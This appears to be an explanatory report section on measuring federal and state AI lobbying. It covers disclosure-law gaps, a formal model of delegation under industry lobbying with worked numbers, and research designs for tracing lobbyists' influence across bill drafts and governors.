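Companies and lobbying firms report their federal lobbying every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. They give a total for spending or income and list the subjects, bills and agencies involved, but they do not divide the total by subject or state which side they took. A company that reports $5 million for a quarter and lists AI, taxes and chip exports could have spent almost none of it on AI or almost all of it. There is therefore no official total for federal AI lobbying in 2025 or 2026, and any published total depends on how an analyst divided the amounts in such reports.

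Counting the organisations that list AI as a lobbying subject avoids having to divide each one's spending between AI and other subjects. But the count gives a hospital association that followed one bill the same weight as OpenAI, and it can rise simply because more industries have started to use AI.

Much influence never appears in the federal lobbying register. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who calls the president, as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly did before Trump cancelled his signing in May 2026, is unlikely to qualify. Testimony and public comments do not count as lobbying contacts, and grants to researchers usually fall outside the register. States keep their own lobbying registers, and super PACs report to election authorities.

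Organisations that lobby for their own interests report their estimated annual lobbying costs to the EU's Transparency Register in broad bands. The register covers lobbying of the EU institutions but generally not of national governments, so it would miss much of Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's lobbying over the AI Act.

### A model of delegation and lobbying

Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, offer a formal model of how legislators decide what power to give an agency when they know that an industry will lobby it. The players are Congress, the agency and one interest group that represents the industry. They act in this order:

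1. The group offers Congress contributions that depend on what law it passes.
2. Congress sets a default rule and a limit on how far the agency may depart from it. That limit is the agency's discretion.
3. Something happens that Congress could not foresee, and it changes what any given rule will achieve. The agency and the group both observe it.
4. The agency proposes a rule.
5. The group lobbies to weaken the proposal, and the final rule takes effect.

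On the strictness scale used earlier, the industry's ideal is 0. Let *a* be the agency's ideal, *c* the industry's cost of lobbying and *b* the burden each unit of lobbying puts on the agency. If the law gives the agency enough discretion, the final outcome is a − b/(2c), or 0 if that figure is negative.

If the agency's ideal is 5, the burden is 2, the cost is 1 and nothing unforeseen happens, the outcome is 5 − 2/2, or 4. The agency expects resistance, so it proposes 8, and the group lobbies it down to 4. If the burden is 10 instead, the agency proposes nothing and the group has no need to lobby. A researcher who measured influence by spending would find none in the second case, even though the threat of lobbying had given the group everything it wanted.

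In the model, Congress also has a reason to choose an agency stricter than itself. If Congress's ideal is 4, it does best in the first example with an agency whose ideal is 5, because lobbying will bring the outcome down to 4. With an agency whose ideal is also 4, the outcome would be 3.

The discretion Congress grants depends on uncertainty and on this expected gap. If Congress cares only about policy, discretion equals the largest possible shock minus the gap between the outcome Congress wants and the one it expects after lobbying. With shocks of up to 3 points, Congress gives the stricter agency 3 points of discretion and the agency that agrees with it 2 points. If shocks could reach 5 points, both agencies would get 2 points more. If Congress also values contributions, the default rule moves towards the industry's ideal.

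Unforeseen events are common in frontier AI, so the model predicts that legislators will give an overseer broad discretion. The FRONTIER Act fits this prediction because it leaves much of its safety standard to an under secretary's rules. But one bill that has not passed is weak evidence for the model, and its drafters may have delegated the standard only because they lacked the expertise to write it themselves.

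The model also leaves out much of the politics of AI. Its only interest group wants no regulation, but in practice safety groups and unions also lobby, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules. The model has no president who can veto the law. Lobbying in the model puts pressure on officials but gives them no information, although Groll and O'Halloran describe earlier models in which it does. In one of those, politicians may do better by delegating to a biased agency, because interest groups then reveal more useful information.

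### When a request matches the result

Many claims about influence rest on comparing what a group wanted with what the law contains. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between the two does not by itself establish capture. The decision-maker may already have held the same view.

Suppose a trade association asks legislators to remove ten provisions from a bill, and they remove six. The association can claim a 60% success rate. But if the governor had already told the bill's author that she would veto five of those six, the association's lobbying can explain at most one of the removals. Anyone who didn't know about that conversation couldn't tell that the 60% figure overstated the association's influence.

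Studies can also underestimate lobbyists' influence. Lobbyists may ask for more than they expect, so an apparent partial defeat may be all they wanted. They may persuade a bill's author to leave a provision out of the first draft, and their influence then won't show up in later changes to the text. A group that loses may have prevented a worse result. A governor who agreed with the industry before a bill arrived may have formed her opinion over years of meetings with its executives.

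Companies also adjust their positions to what they think will happen. A lab that expects a bill to pass may endorse it to gain goodwill, and it then looks as if the lab asked for the bill and got it. This makes it hard to interpret the labs' support for Illinois's audits, for example.

### Comparisons that would tell more

Researchers could learn more about lobbyists' influence from successive drafts of a bill than from the final text. For each change, they would record who asked for it, when, and whether the governor's staff raised the same point. They would also need to include requests that failed, because counting only successes would overstate that influence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both changed substantially between drafts, and public-records requests might show which changes each governor's office sought.

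*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring how strongly a policy emphasises each of five goals, including safety, national security and civil rights. This could help researchers compare long or numerous drafts. If the civil-rights score fell between two drafts, for example, a researcher would know to look for changes in how the bill treats civil rights. But because the scores measure emphasis, they could miss the removal of penalties from a bill that kept every mention of safety. They also don't show who requested a change.

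Another approach is to compare similar bills that needed approval from different people. The states would have to be alike in other ways, and such states are hard to find. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* reports Chinnu Parinandi's finding that party alignments and institutional capacity shape which kinds of AI policy states adopt. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how American AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan, became partisan. Similar bills from 2024 and 2026 may therefore have faced quite different politics.

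Comparing one state before and after a change of governor removes some of these differences. Gavin Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and many of the same legislators and lobbyists will remain in Sacramento. If California then makes audits mandatory, that would be some evidence that Newsom had been the obstacle. The agent incidents of 2026 could also explain the change, so researchers would need to compare California with a similar state that kept its governor. If California's law became three points stricter and the other state's became one point stricter, the new governor could account for at most about two points, provided the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
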